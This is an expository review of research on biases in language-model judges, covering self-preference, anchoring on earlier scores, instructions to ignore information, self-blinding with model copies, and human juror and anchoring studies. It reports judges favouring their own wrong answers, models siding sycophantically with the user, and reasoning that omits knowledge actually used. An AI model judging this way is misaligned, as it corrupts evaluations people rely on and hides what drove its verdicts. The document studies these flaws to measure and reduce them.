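A judge can show a positive rank bias without recognising its own work. A doctor who thinks dosage matters most will discuss it in her own answers and prefer other people's answers that do the same. She would show a positive rank bias even if she had forgotten which answers were hers. It is also unclear whether each judge or its seven rivals ranked the answers in this study more accurately, because doctors have not finished reviewing them.

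### Recognition or predictability?

In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that language models could to some extent tell their own texts from those of people and other models, and that models that were better at this also favoured their own texts more. They proposed what is now called the self-recognition hypothesis, that a judge favours a text partly because it detects that the text is its own. If so, a disguise good enough to prevent detection should reduce the bias.

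Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri offered a rival explanation in the same year, which is that judges prefer text they find predictable. The usual measure of predictability is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | earlier tokens))

N is the number of tokens in the text, and p is the probability the model assigns to each token given the ones before it. If the model gives every token a probability of 1/2, the perplexity is 2, and if it gives every token 1/10, the perplexity is 10. A model writes by choosing tokens to which it assigns high probability, so its own text usually has low perplexity for it. If this explanation is right, a judge can favour its own text without knowing who wrote it, and it would favour another writer's text just as much if that text were equally predictable.

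Models process their own text differently from other text. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) measured how uncertain five models were about the next token while reading answers to 20 prompts. Every model was least uncertain when it read its own answers. Across model sizes, this effect was essentially absent at about 2 billion parameters and largest at about 70 billion. The result fits both explanations, because a judge might also use its low uncertainty to recognise its own text.

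*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) compares two explanations for why judges favor their own outputs: that they find them predictable, and that they recognize them. In one test, judges decided whether a program would pass a given check, and running the program gave the true answer. The researchers divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own failures by the rate at which it wrongly passed unrelated models' failures, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. Among the programs that the judges found most predictable, the ratio was still 1.48, so predictability cannot be the whole explanation. The ratio was 1.88 for programs that the judge identified as its own and 0.72 for its own programs that it failed to identify. On a test of following instructions, however, the ratio for the most predictable answers was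 0.94, and recognition made little difference.

Preference might also influence recognition, since a judge may guess that it wrote a program because it thinks the program is correct. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Davidson and colleagues that supports this. When they asked models to pick out their own answers, the models picked whichever answer seemed best, regardless of who had written it. Models are also poor at naming a text's author. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), models had to say which of ten models had written a text, and their accuracy was close to the 10% expected by chance. When asked whether a text was their own, they nearly always said no.

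Disguising the text is a better test than a correlation of whether recognition causes the preference. If it does, making a judge's own answer harder to recognise should reduce the preference, even though the answer is no worse.

### Swapping two words

In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2026) ran this test with multiple-choice questions about English texts that averaged around 4,200 words.

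1. Five models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to the much larger DeepSeek-V3, each chose one of four options and gave a short reason.
2. Each model then acted as judge. It saw the text, the question and two unlabelled answers, one of which was often its own, and chose the better one.
3. The judge saw every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. The researchers discarded the pair if the verdict changed.
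4. They also discarded pairs in which both answers were right or both were wrong.

In every remaining pair, one answer was right and the other wrong. Self-preference is harmless when the judge chooses its own correct answer, but Mahbub and Feng call it harmful when the judge chooses its own wrong answer over another model's correct one. DeepSeek-V3 chose its own answer over other models' answers 73% of the time, but its answer was the correct one only 66% of the time.

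To disguise an answer, the researchers had a separate model replace two words of the judge's reasoning with synonyms, avoiding common function words and words from the question. They left the rival's answer unchanged. This made all the judges less likely to choose their own wrong answers. The table gives the results for four further judges that Mahbub and Feng added to the original five. Accuracy covers only the pairs in which the judge's own answer was wrong. Recognition is how often the judge could pick out its own answer when asked.

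| Judge | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Recognition before (%) | Recognition after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8 | 33.5 | 8.3 | 7.1 |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8 | 32.2 | 67.0 | 65.9 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3 | 31.4 | 76.2 | 72.9 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6 | 63.9 | 46.2 | 42.8 |

The gains are real but small, and three of the four judges still chose their own wrong answer about two-thirds of the time. The results only partly fit the self-recognition hypothesis. Mistral Small's accuracy improved the most, although it almost never identified its own answer even before the change.

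The synonym swap seems to affect something specific to a model reading its own text, rather than just making the answers slightly worse. Mahbub and Feng had other models judge the same altered answers, and these judges changed their preferences much less than the models that wrote the answers did. Thirty human annotators compared 500 answers before and after the change and saw no difference in quality.

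Reducing a judge's preference for its own answers lowers its accuracy when those answers are right. Across all pairs in which one answer was right, six of the nine judges became more accurate after the swap. DeepSeek-V3 became 2.8 points less accurate, even though it had the strongest harmful self-preference. It must have stopped choosing more of its own right answers than wrong ones.

### Why the bias came back

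If swapping in two synonyms helps a little, removing the whole difference in style should help a lot. Mahbub and Feng therefore had the judge paraphrase the rival's answer. Both answers were then in the judge's style, so it could no longer use style to tell which was its own.

Harmful self-preference increased, and the judges became better at identifying their original answers. Mahbub and Feng attribute this to the judge favouring the answer it agreed with, since the two answers still supported different options. A model that misread the text when answering the question will probably misread it again when judging. It can then recognise its own answer by the conclusion, which no paraphrase that preserves meaning can hide. The paraphrase may also have weakened the rival's argument, which would produce the same result. The annotators checked the synonym swaps, not the paraphrases, so their check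 doesn't rule this out.

To separate the effects of style and opinion, the researchers swapped the reasoning, so that the judge's wrong option came with reasoning written by the rival and the rival's right option came with reasoning written by the judge. The three larger models became more likely to choose the right option, so who wrote the reasoning affected their choices even when it supported an option they had rejected. The two smaller models became less accurate. This experiment doesn't fully isolate style either, since a model's own reasoning may contain the kind of argument that sways it.

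If agreement drives part of the effect, "self-preference" is partly the wrong name for it, because the judge would favour the same mistaken conclusion whoever wrote it.

### How much self-preference is there to remove?

To measure harmful self-preference, researchers select questions that the judge answered wrongly. The judge is least able to judge these questions, so it will choose many wrong answers whoever wrote them. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had already subtracted an independent estimate of each answer's quality from the judge's score. This separates self-preference from good writing, but not from poor judgment.

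Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added the missing control. For each question, they took the judge's own wrong answer and measured the probability that the judge would vote for it over a better answer. They then replaced the judge's answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured the probability again:

excess = P(vote for own wrong answer) − P(vote for another model's wrong answer)

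The better answer stays the same when another model's wrong answer replaces the judge's own. In Mahbub and Feng's reading test, for example, Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 35.3% and other models' wrong answers about 28.8%. Only the difference of 6.5 percentage points is evidence of self-preference.

Roytburg and colleagues applied this correction to the designs of four earlier studies. On average, it removed 89.6% of the measured self-preference. About half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant. The table shows how much the outcome varied.

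| Judge | Task | Probability of voting for own wrong or inferior answer (%) | Excess over other models' answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Reading comprehension | 30.0 | −6.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Reading comprehension | 33.5 | −7.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Reading comprehension | 35.3 | +6.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Mathematics | 42.7 | +1.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Mathematics | 54.1 | +20.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | General knowledge | 65.4 | +23.3 |
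| GPT-4 | News summaries | 49.2 | −17.8 |

The 89.6% is an average of percentage reductions, some of which exceed 100% because the excess became negative, so it hides judges that still have a substantial bias. Larger models tended to keep more of the excess. On general-knowledge questions, the excess for Qwen2.5 models rose steadily with size, from 2.8 points at 3 billion parameters to 19.3 at 72 billion. The average remaining excess might be higher for today's strongest judges, which this study did not include.

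The negative result for GPT-4 is striking because it comes from the news summaries that Panickssery and colleagues used. It is also one of the less secure results, because two summaries can both be worse than a third and still differ in quality, whereas wrong answers to a multiple-choice question are equally wrong. The summaries that replaced GPT-4's came from newer models, including DeepSeek-V3, and some may have been better. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers could use a stricter comparison, limited to replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. This produced similar results with more statistical uncertainty.

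Engineers can use the correction to choose a remedy. If a judge votes for a wrong answer because it can't solve the problem, disguising the author won't help, but a more capable judge might. Even with the correction, it isn't safe for a model to grade itself. A judge is weakest on the questions it gets wrong, and its own model gets all of those wrong, while other models get some of them right. So even a judge that treats all wrong answers alike will give its own model more undeserved wins than it gives the others.

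### Comparing answers of equal quality

Another way to separate self-preference from quality is to compare answers that are equally good. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 20 models to 100 everyday requests, such as how to clean a showerhead. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were not among the 20, scored each answer from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.25. The researchers treated two answers as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25.

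Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good answers by others, in both orders. The measure is

self-preference = own-choice rate − baseline rate

The own-choice rate is the share of pairs in which the judge chose its own answer both times. The baseline is how often it chose a designated answer both times when other models wrote both answers. Eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured others, and three showed no clear bias. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat favoured itself most, with an own-choice rate of 74.1%, 30.7 percentage points above its baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured others most, with a rate of 19.3%, 22.9 points below its baseline of 42.2%.

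The baseline can't fully remove a judge's general preference for a particular style, although Yang and colleagues argue that it does. Each answer in a baseline pair takes a turn as the designated one, so the baseline is half the rate at which the judge makes a consistent choice. This corrects for indecision, but a judge that prefers numbered lists and also writes them will still appear to favour itself.

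The equal scores are approximate too. GPT-5 and Gemini differed by 0.54 points on average when they scored the same answer, more than twice the margin that defines a tie. If they both overrate one model's answers, that model will appear to undervalue itself when it is judging correctly. The main conclusions still held when the researchers varied the margin from 0 to 0.75, and human experts agreed with the automatic labels in 79.8% of deliberately difficult cases. The size of each model's bias is uncertain, but the results give little support to the idea that all judges favour themselves.

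Ansari and colleagues found a positive bias in all eight of their judges because they used a broader measure. They compared each judge's opinion of its own answer with other judges' opinions of the same answer, so the measure includes any preference the judge has for qualities its own writing happens to share. This broader measure may be more useful for someone choosing a judge for a leaderboard, because a model gains places whether the judge prefers those qualities or favors the answer because it is its own.

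### Guessing the author from an abstract

Human authors can also reveal themselves through their ideas. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) gave two models the titles and abstracts of scientific papers published after the models' training data ended. For each paper, the models ranked five possible authors. One was the real last author, and the other four usually worked on similar topics.

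Qwen2.5 72B ranked the real author first for 42% of papers. Twenty graduate researchers, who each assessed five machine learning papers in the same way, did so for 11%. Random guessing would give 20%, so the human result is oddly low, and the model's ability is better judged against chance than against these researchers. More experienced reviewers who know the field might also do better than graduate students.

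The models seem to have relied mainly on topic. Qwen's accuracy rose to 69% when the four wrong candidates came from unrelated fields. The accuracy of the other model, Llama 3 70B, fell from 40% to 37% when a different database supplied closer matches. Authors with few publications were about as easy to identify as those with many, so fame doesn't explain the result.

A reviewer with a few suspects in mind could therefore use a model to narrow them down. Identifying an author without a list is much harder, and in preliminary trials the models often suggested people who weren't in the data. Gloire and Mitra told the models to identify the author, and did not test whether a model asked only to score a paper would make the same guess, or whether the guess would change the score.

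### What blinding can promise

Without author labels, identical texts get the same average score, whoever wrote them. Blinding can't guarantee this for different texts of equal quality, because the judge may respond to the same differences that identify the authors. Removing all these differences would mean removing the answers' conclusions, which the judge is supposed to assess. Mahbub and Feng reach a similar view and suggest the more modest aim of stopping the judge from relying too heavily on what it already believes.

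Disguising style is still worthwhile where style is irrelevant to the task. In a smaller experiment on code, Mahbub and Feng had another model restructure the judge's programs without changing what they did. The judges then became better, or at least no worse, at choosing another model's working program over their own faulty one. A fair procedure would rewrite both programs, ideally with a third model, but Mahbub and Feng did not test this.

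A simpler solution to self-preference is to keep a model from judging any contest in which it has an answer. This works whether the bias comes from recognition, predictability or shared belief. The rule should probably cover related models too. In the coding test by Pombal and colleagues, GPT-5 wrongly passed a related OpenAI model's failures about 12 times as often as those of unrelated models, though strong models' mistakes are also harder to spot.

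Nobody can exclude a judge that knows a human author's field from its training, but removing the author's name is still useful. If the judge's guesses about who wrote a text are wrong more than half the time, they reveal less about the author's prestige than seeing the name would.

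## Can a model judge ignore information it has been shown?

Telling a model judge to ignore information is easier than removing it. In court, when a witness mentions something the jury shouldn't hear, such as an old conviction, the trial judge routinely tells the jurors to disregard it and the trial continues. A prompt can give a language model the same instruction in one sentence.

### Jurors and arbitrary numbers

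*The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined the results of 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence moved verdicts toward the side it favored, and an instruction to disregard it did not cancel the effect. Jurors may comply better when the judge gives a reason, and the type of reason seems to matter. *Inadmissible testimony, instructions to disregard, and the jury* (Kassin and Sommers, 1997) compared two reasons for excluding a wiretap recording. Mock jurors convicted less often when the judge called the recording unreliable than when the judge called it illegal. An illegal recording can still be accurate, so a juror who wants to reach the right verdict has a motive to use it anyway.

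Telling jurors to disregard evidence can also backfire. *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* (Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara, 2024) describes a 1950s experiment in which mock jurors who learned that the defendant had insurance awarded more money if the judge had told them to disregard it than if nobody had objected. Psychologists' two main explanations are that trying to suppress a thought can keep it active, especially in someone with a lot else to remember, and that people resist being told what they may not consider. *Can Jurors Ignore Inadmissible Evidence*, a summary of two studies, reports that other jurors sometimes over-correct, trying so hard to ignore the evidence that they lean towards the defendant.

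Sandberg and colleagues tried to improve on the plain instruction with four additions. Jurors promised in advance to disregard inadmissible evidence, wrote advice for future jurors, heard a substantive reason for the exclusion, and heard the defence question the prosecution's motives. Among 624 people who read about a fatal shooting in a bar fight, those who received all four additions convicted least often. However, the defendant's old conviction had no measurable effect on verdicts, so there was no clear bias to remove. The additions may simply have made jurors more lenient, since one of them included a defence argument that the prosecution's case was weak.

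Warnings against arbitrary numbers have done little better. Wilson, Houston and colleagues (1996), in *A New Look at Anchoring Effects*, asked 408 students to estimate how many physicians were in the local phone book. Students who had seen no number guessed 219 on average. The others first copied down a large "ID number" and compared it with the number of physicians. Most of them were also warned that numbers in their heads could affect their answers. Every group that saw the ID number guessed significantly more than 219, regardless of the warning's content or timing.

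The warnings had some effect. Students who were told in advance that large numbers raise estimates gave average estimates of about 490 to 540, while those falsely told that large numbers lower estimates averaged 641. The students apparently adjusted against the bias they had been told about, but could not know how far to adjust. Wilson and Brekke's account predicts this, because it includes knowing the size of a bias as one condition for correcting it.

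A warning may work better against a number people come up with themselves, such as the freezing point of water when they estimate that of vodka, than against one they are given. Epley and Gilovich argue in *When Effortful Thinking Influences Judgmental Anchoring* that people deliberately adjust from their own number, whereas a number from someone else biases them in a different way. Norris (2019) describes one of their experiments, in which a warning made people adjust more only when the number was their own, but the experiment had only 48 participants. A score in a model's prompt comes from outside, so the human evidence gives little reason to expect a warning to remove the score's influence.

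### A low score from an earlier round

Developers often have a model revise an answer until a judge accepts it. The score from the last round may still be in the prompt when the judge scores the new version. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested what this does to the new score. The researchers, who work at the messaging company Infobip, used 20 texts of moderate to good quality, five each in summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual question answering. Eight models scored each text from 0 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counted as acceptance. The prompt came in three versions:

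- The first contained the task, the text and the scoring criteria.
- The second also said that the text was a revision.
- The third also gave an attempt number and a prior score, which the researchers drew at random from between 0 and 3.99.

The texts never changed, so a judge that scored each one independently would give the same average under all three versions. The experiment produced 185,271 valid verdicts. The table compares the third version with the first.

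| Judge | Change in average score | Change in acceptance rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

The drop in score is statistically significant for every judge except Llama 3.1 8B, although for Llama 3.3 70B it is too small to matter. The effect also varies by type of text, averaging −0.05 for code review and about −0.3 for the other three types. For Claude, the 95% confidence interval runs from −1.14 to −0.25.

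This may not be anchoring in the usual sense. On one creative-writing text, GPT-4.1 gave an average score of 5.00 with no metadata, 4.80 with the revision note and 4.36 with the prior score. Raising the prior score from 1.0 to 3.9 made almost no difference, although a more distant anchor should shift the score more. The judge may have lowered its scores because the text had already failed once, which any prior score below 4 would indicate.

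The experiment shows that the judges' verdicts were not independent of earlier ones, and a developer who asks for a fresh verdict usually wants independence. This does not prove that the judges were irrational because, as with the random university names, the models had no evidence that the prior scores were random.

### Why the same warning failed on one task and worked on another

Kapetanovic and colleagues then tried two remedies. The first was chain-of-thought, in which the judge analysed each criterion separately before giving a score. The second was a prompt that warned the judge to disregard prior scores, attempt numbers and revision metadata, and ended with "Metadata MUST NOT influence your judgment." They tested both on GPT-4.1 with a single summarisation text, using prior scores of 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.9.

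| Prompt | Score without metadata | Score with metadata | Shift | Rise in score per extra point of prior score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 | 0.27 |
| Warning | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 | −0.01 |
| Chain-of-thought | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 | 0.51 |

The warning raised the judge's scores overall but left the shift due to metadata as large as before. The score of the text with metadata rose from 3.82 to 4.04, and the score without metadata rose by slightly more.

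The last column shows that, under the ordinary prompt, a prior score of 3.9 produced a new score about 0.8 points higher than a prior score of 1.0 did. The warning eliminated this difference, but GPT-4.1 still scored the text lower whenever the metadata was present. Chain-of-thought instead made the judge's scores follow the prior score almost twice as closely.

The second task came from a system that checks whether messaging campaigns comply with the rules. GPT-4.1 sorted 219 messages into three categories, with and without metadata that suggested a wrong category. The last column counts the verdicts that were correct without the metadata but changed to the suggested category with it.

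| Prompt | Accuracy without metadata (%) | Accuracy with metadata (%) | Change (points) | Correct verdicts that changed to the suggested category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.3 | 68.5 | −7.8 | 17 of 167 |
| Warning | 74.4 | 74.4 | 0.0 | 7 of 163 |
| Chain-of-thought | 68.0 | 62.6 | −5.5 | 20 of 149 |

With the warning, the estimated loss of accuracy was zero, though the confidence interval includes losses of up to 5 points. Seven correct verdicts changed to the suggested category, but other verdicts changed from wrong to right and offset them. The improvement over the ordinary prompt was still statistically significant.

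The two results are compatible if the warning removes the influence of the metadata's content but not of its presence. A suggested category does harm through its content, by pointing to a particular wrong answer. The presence of metadata favours no category, but it can make a judge stricter and so lower its scores. The form of the verdict may also matter, because a small shift in the judge's assessment can change a score without changing which category the judge chooses.

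This explanation fits the data, but the experiment did not test it, and some of the results are less clear. On a further 222 messages, the metadata contained a real mistake by an earlier classifier. The ordinary GPT-4.1 judge corrected 21.6% of these mistakes when it couldn't see the old category and 11.3% when it could. With the warning, the rates were 29.7% and 22.5%, so some of the influence remained. Real mistakes are probably more plausible than randomly chosen ones, since GPT-4.1 made about two-thirds of the same mistakes without seeing the old category.

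The failure on scores comes from one model and one text. Hundreds of repeated calls measure the average for that text precisely, but they do not show how the model would score other texts, and the main experiment found large differences between texts. This experiment also had no control with an irrelevant number, such as a ticket number of 2.3, so we cannot tell whether the prior score, the attempt number or the changed layout lowered the scores. Every prior score was below the pass mark, so we also cannot tell whether a high one would raise scores.

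Some judges ignore information they are supposed to use. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) had judges grade answers against a reference answer, which the researchers sometimes swapped for a different one. The judges followed the reference almost perfectly when it agreed with what they already believed, but often ignored it when it didn't. Wilson and colleagues similarly found that people who knew more about a question were less affected by an arbitrary number. Telling a judge to ignore a hint is therefore likely to work best when the judge could have worked out the answer without it, though neither experiment tested this directly.

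### Naming the bias

A more general warning names a bias without identifying the text that causes it. Sumita, Takeuchi and Kashima (2024), in *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, borrowed two techniques that researchers use to get better labels from paid crowdworkers. One is a reminder, such as "Please answer the following question while being aware of order bias." The other asks workers to answer as they think most people would.

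The researchers tried both on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which compared answers by 16 models to 50 questions. Each judge saw every pair twice, the second time with the biasing feature moved to the other answer. In the bandwagon test, the researchers told the judge the first time that most people preferred one answer, and the second time that most people preferred the other. A judge that chose the supposed favourite both times changed its verdict either because of the claim or by chance. The table shows how often this happened and gives the equivalent figure for two other biases.

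| Behaviour in both comparisons | GPT-3.5, ordinary (%) | GPT-3.5, reminder (%) | GPT-4, ordinary (%) | GPT-4, reminder (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the supposed favourite | 52.4 | 26.0 | 21.4 | 14.2 |
| Chose the same position | 24.2 | 23.6 | 15.2 | 15.3 |
| Chose the answer marked "(You)" | 7.6 | 5.2 | 2.5 | 2.7 |

The reminder clearly reduced the bandwagon effect but barely changed position bias, perhaps because every answer has to appear somewhere in the prompt and there is no separate sentence for the judge to ignore. The phrase "order bias" also doesn't tell the judge which position it overrates. GPT-3.5 favoured the first answer and GPT-4 the second. The reminder didn't reduce GPT-3.5's preference for longer answers either. With the reminder, GPT-4 went from a small preference for longer answers to an even smaller preference for shorter ones.

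The other technique used with crowdsourcing workers backfired badly. When GPT-3.5 was prompted to answer as most people would, it chose the supposed favourite both times in 95.5% of pairs. This is unsurprising, since the prompt already included a claim about what most people thought.

These tests measured consistency rather than accuracy, and a judge choosing at random would pick the favourite both times in 25% of pairs. The models are also old, but the pattern agrees with newer results. In 2026, Yin and colleagues warned judges about fake authority, which is also visible in the text, and the warning helped considerably. Reminders are also limited because whoever writes one must know in advance which bias to name, as Sumita and colleagues point out.

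### Asking a copy that never saw the information

To follow an instruction to ignore a fact, a judge must work out what it would have decided without that fact. This is notoriously hard for people, who can't accurately reconstruct what they would have expected once they know how something turned out. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can do it. Unlike with a person, an experimenter can find out what a model would have decided by asking it again without the fact.

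They gave GPT-4.1 and the small model Qwen2.5 7B 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. Each appeared in eight versions that combined two genders with four racial groups, and in a blinded version that mentioned neither. The researchers measured each response on a logarithmic scale:

response = ln(P(yes) ÷ P(no))

On this scale, a difference of 1.34 would raise a model's probability of saying yes from 50% to 79%, but only from 99% to 99.7%, so a large difference doesn't necessarily change the verdict. The table shows the average distance between each model's response and its own blinded response.

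| Prompt | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Race and gender shown, no instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| "Don't discriminate" | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| "Ignore race and gender" | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| "Answer as if you didn't know" | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Redacted version added to the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the models further from their blinded answers, even though the instructions partly reduced the differences between groups. Suppose a model's blinded answer to an application is 1, and with race shown it gives 1 to white applicants and 2 to Black applicants. If an instruction makes it give 4 to everyone, the gap disappears, but every answer is further from the blinded one. Something like this happened to Qwen, which became more inclined to say yes under all three instructions.

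Some corrections went too far. In a scholarship decision, GPT-4.1 originally favoured men by 0.67. When asked how it would have answered without knowing the applicant's gender, it favoured women by 1.95.

Redacting a prompt after the model has seen the full version may not remove the original's influence, as the last row of the table shows. Christian and Mazor first showed the model the full case, then added a version without race or gender and told it to consider only that version. The differences between groups were no longer significant, but the answers were still far from the blinded ones. The original text was still in the conversation, and the model computed its answer from all of it.

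Their solution is to let the model consult a copy of itself:

1. The model reads the full case and an instruction to ignore certain facts.
2. It writes a new prompt without those facts and sends it to a fresh copy of itself.
3. The copy answers from the new prompt alone.
4. The original model reads the copy's answer and gives the final verdict.

The models were unreliable at the second step. GPT-4.1 called the copy in 24% of cases when the prompt told it to ignore race and gender, and almost never when the prompt told it not to discriminate. The new prompts it wrote never stated the person's gender, but a third of those written after the instruction to ignore race and gender revealed it through pronouns. For the main test, the researchers therefore supplied the answers of correctly blinded copies. Both models usually adopted the copy's answer. Their responses were then closer to the blinded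 ones than with any instruction alone, and no longer differed significantly by race or gender.

The fourth step can also go wrong. In a second experiment, the models read both parties' accounts of 60 disputes, such as one between roommates about washing up, and took a side in each. Both models strongly favoured whichever side the prompt called "my side". When told not to be sycophantic, GPT-4.1 became significantly biased against the user instead. When it could see the verdict of a copy of itself that knew the parties only by letters, it adopted that verdict 83% of the time when the verdict favoured the user and 76% of the time when it did not.

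Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic, but the difference may not be enough to show that. The model that gives the final verdict still sees which side is the user's, so the bias that affects its own judgment may also affect how much it trusts the copy's. For a model judge, a simple remedy is to skip the fourth step and use the copy's verdict, which makes the procedure ordinary blinding with a model doing the redaction.

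### Knowledge that is not in the prompt

A copy has the same training as the original, so leaving information out of its prompt won't hide anything the model already learned. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested whether models can ignore what they learned in training. They told nine models to forecast events using only what was known before January 2023. Some of the events happened before the models' training data ended, and others happened afterwards. If the models had followed the instruction, they would have forecast both groups about equally well.

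The instruction closed 48% of the gap between the two groups. The later events might just have been harder to predict, so Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, had an average squared error of 0.136, compared with 0.204 for GPT-5.1, whose data ended earlier. But the two models did about equally well on events that neither could have known about.

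Models trained to reason at length left a larger gap than the others, even though 98.8% of their written reasoning did not mention later events. Reading a judge's reasoning is therefore a poor way to check whether it ignored something. A judge that saw a famous paper or the answer to a benchmark question in training might base its verdict on that knowledge without mentioning it in its explanation.

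Recent models also have trouble keeping information out of what they write. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave five leading models a secret word and asked each to write a story without revealing it. None of the stories contained the word, but another model, given a story and two possible words, picked the secret one up to 79% of the time, because the word had influenced the setting and imagery. When told to actively hide the word, most of the models over-corrected, as the jurors did, and steered so far away from it that the guesser did worse than chance.

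### Instruct or remove?

If information is irrelevant and separate from the answer, it is better to remove it. A prior score or author label cannot affect the verdict if it is not in the prompt, though removing it can still change the general level of scores. In *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026), judges often gave a text their lowest scores when its filename contained no information about the author.

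Telling a judge to ignore information takes less effort than removing it. In the Infobip experiment, the warning added only 6% to the number of tokens, whereas having a model redact each case requires at least one more call. But the developer doesn't know whether the instruction works until someone has tested it on that judge and task, and the test requires verdicts from the same judge without the information. A developer who can get those verdicts can usually use them instead of relying on the instruction.

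Developers often do neither. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) covers 49 studies that used model judges on medical text. Four hid the names of the models being judged, three put constraints in the prompt, and 36 reported no measure against bias.

Instructions to ignore a feature are still useful when removing it would damage the answer, as with the answer's length or a citation that may be genuine. Sometimes the judge also needs the information for only part of its work. For example, a judge has to read earlier criticism to check whether a revised report has dealt with it, but not to score the report. A developer can ask for the score first, in a prompt that contains only the report, and then show the judge the criticism in a separate call.

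## Does asking the judge to consider the opposite help?

Telling a judge to ignore something does not tell it what to do instead. Psychologists have had more success asking people to think of reasons why their first view might be wrong.

### Counterarguments in people

In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) compared this instruction with a request to be as fair and unbiased as possible. They ran two experiments, one on how people take in new evidence about a social issue and one on how they test an impression of someone's personality. Some participants were led to consider the opposite, either by the instructions or by materials that made the opposite possibility hard to miss. In both experiments, considering the opposite reduced bias more than the request for fairness did.

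Someone who supports a policy, for example, may think a study with evidence against it is badly designed. Telling her to be fair changes little if she already thinks she is being fair. If she imagines the same study with the opposite result, she may notice that she would have accepted its design.

The technique also works on anchoring, which warnings had failed to remove. In an experiment reported in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer, 2000), a man took a ten-year-old Opel to 60 mechanics and dealers and asked whether a dent was worth repairing. He told half of them that he thought the car should sell for 2,800 German marks, and the other half 5,000 marks, and asked for their own estimates. Before half the experts gave an estimate, he also told them that a friend had called his price too low (or too high, if he had said 5,000) and asked what argued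 against it.

| | Average estimate after hearing 2,800 | Average estimate after hearing 5,000 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No counterarguments | 2,520 | 3,563 | 1,043 |
| Counterarguments first | 2,783 | 3,130 | 347 |

Counterarguments cut the effect of the suggested price by two-thirds. Each average comes from only 15 people, but they all had more than five years' experience and could inspect the car.

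Politeness is another possible explanation. A mechanic may not like to tell a customer that his car is worth much less than he thinks, and the friend's doubts make this easier. Mussweiler and colleagues reply that counterarguments also raised estimates after the low price, when a higher estimate would not have offended the customer. They attribute the result to selective memory search, which Soll and colleagues also describe. When people consider whether the average German car costs more or less than 40,000 marks, they test whether it could cost 40,000. This makes them think of a Mercedes or a BMW, and they still have those cars in mind when they make their own estimate. Looking for reasons against the figure makes them think of cheaper cars too.

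If this is right, it should matter whether people look for reasons for or against the anchor, and an experiment by Chapman and Johnson suggests that it does. They had people compare the chance of a Republican president with the last two digits of their social security number, then estimate that chance. The anchoring effect disappeared when people gave a reason against what the number implied, but not when they gave a reason in favour of it.

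Mussweiler and colleagues argue that considering the opposite is easier than correcting a judgment deliberately, because people don't need to know the direction or size of the bias. This is only partly true of their own experiment, where the experts knew from the friend's opinion which way to argue. Not knowing the size of the bias can also be a problem. In a second experiment, 31 students estimated political probabilities, such as Chancellor Helmut Kohl's chance of winning the next election, after seeing a supposedly random figure of 20% or 80%. Some listed three arguments that the event would happen, some listed three that it would not, and some listed none.

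Students' estimates moved in the direction of the arguments, whichever figure they had seen. Without arguments, students who saw the high figure gave estimates 0.76 standard deviations above those who saw the low one. When students argued against the figure they had seen, the high-figure group ended up 0.38 standard deviations below the low-figure group. With about ten students in each group, this reversal may be due to chance, but it looks like over-correction. Mussweiler and colleagues point out that considering the opposite can distort an accurate judgment if the suspected bias does not exist.

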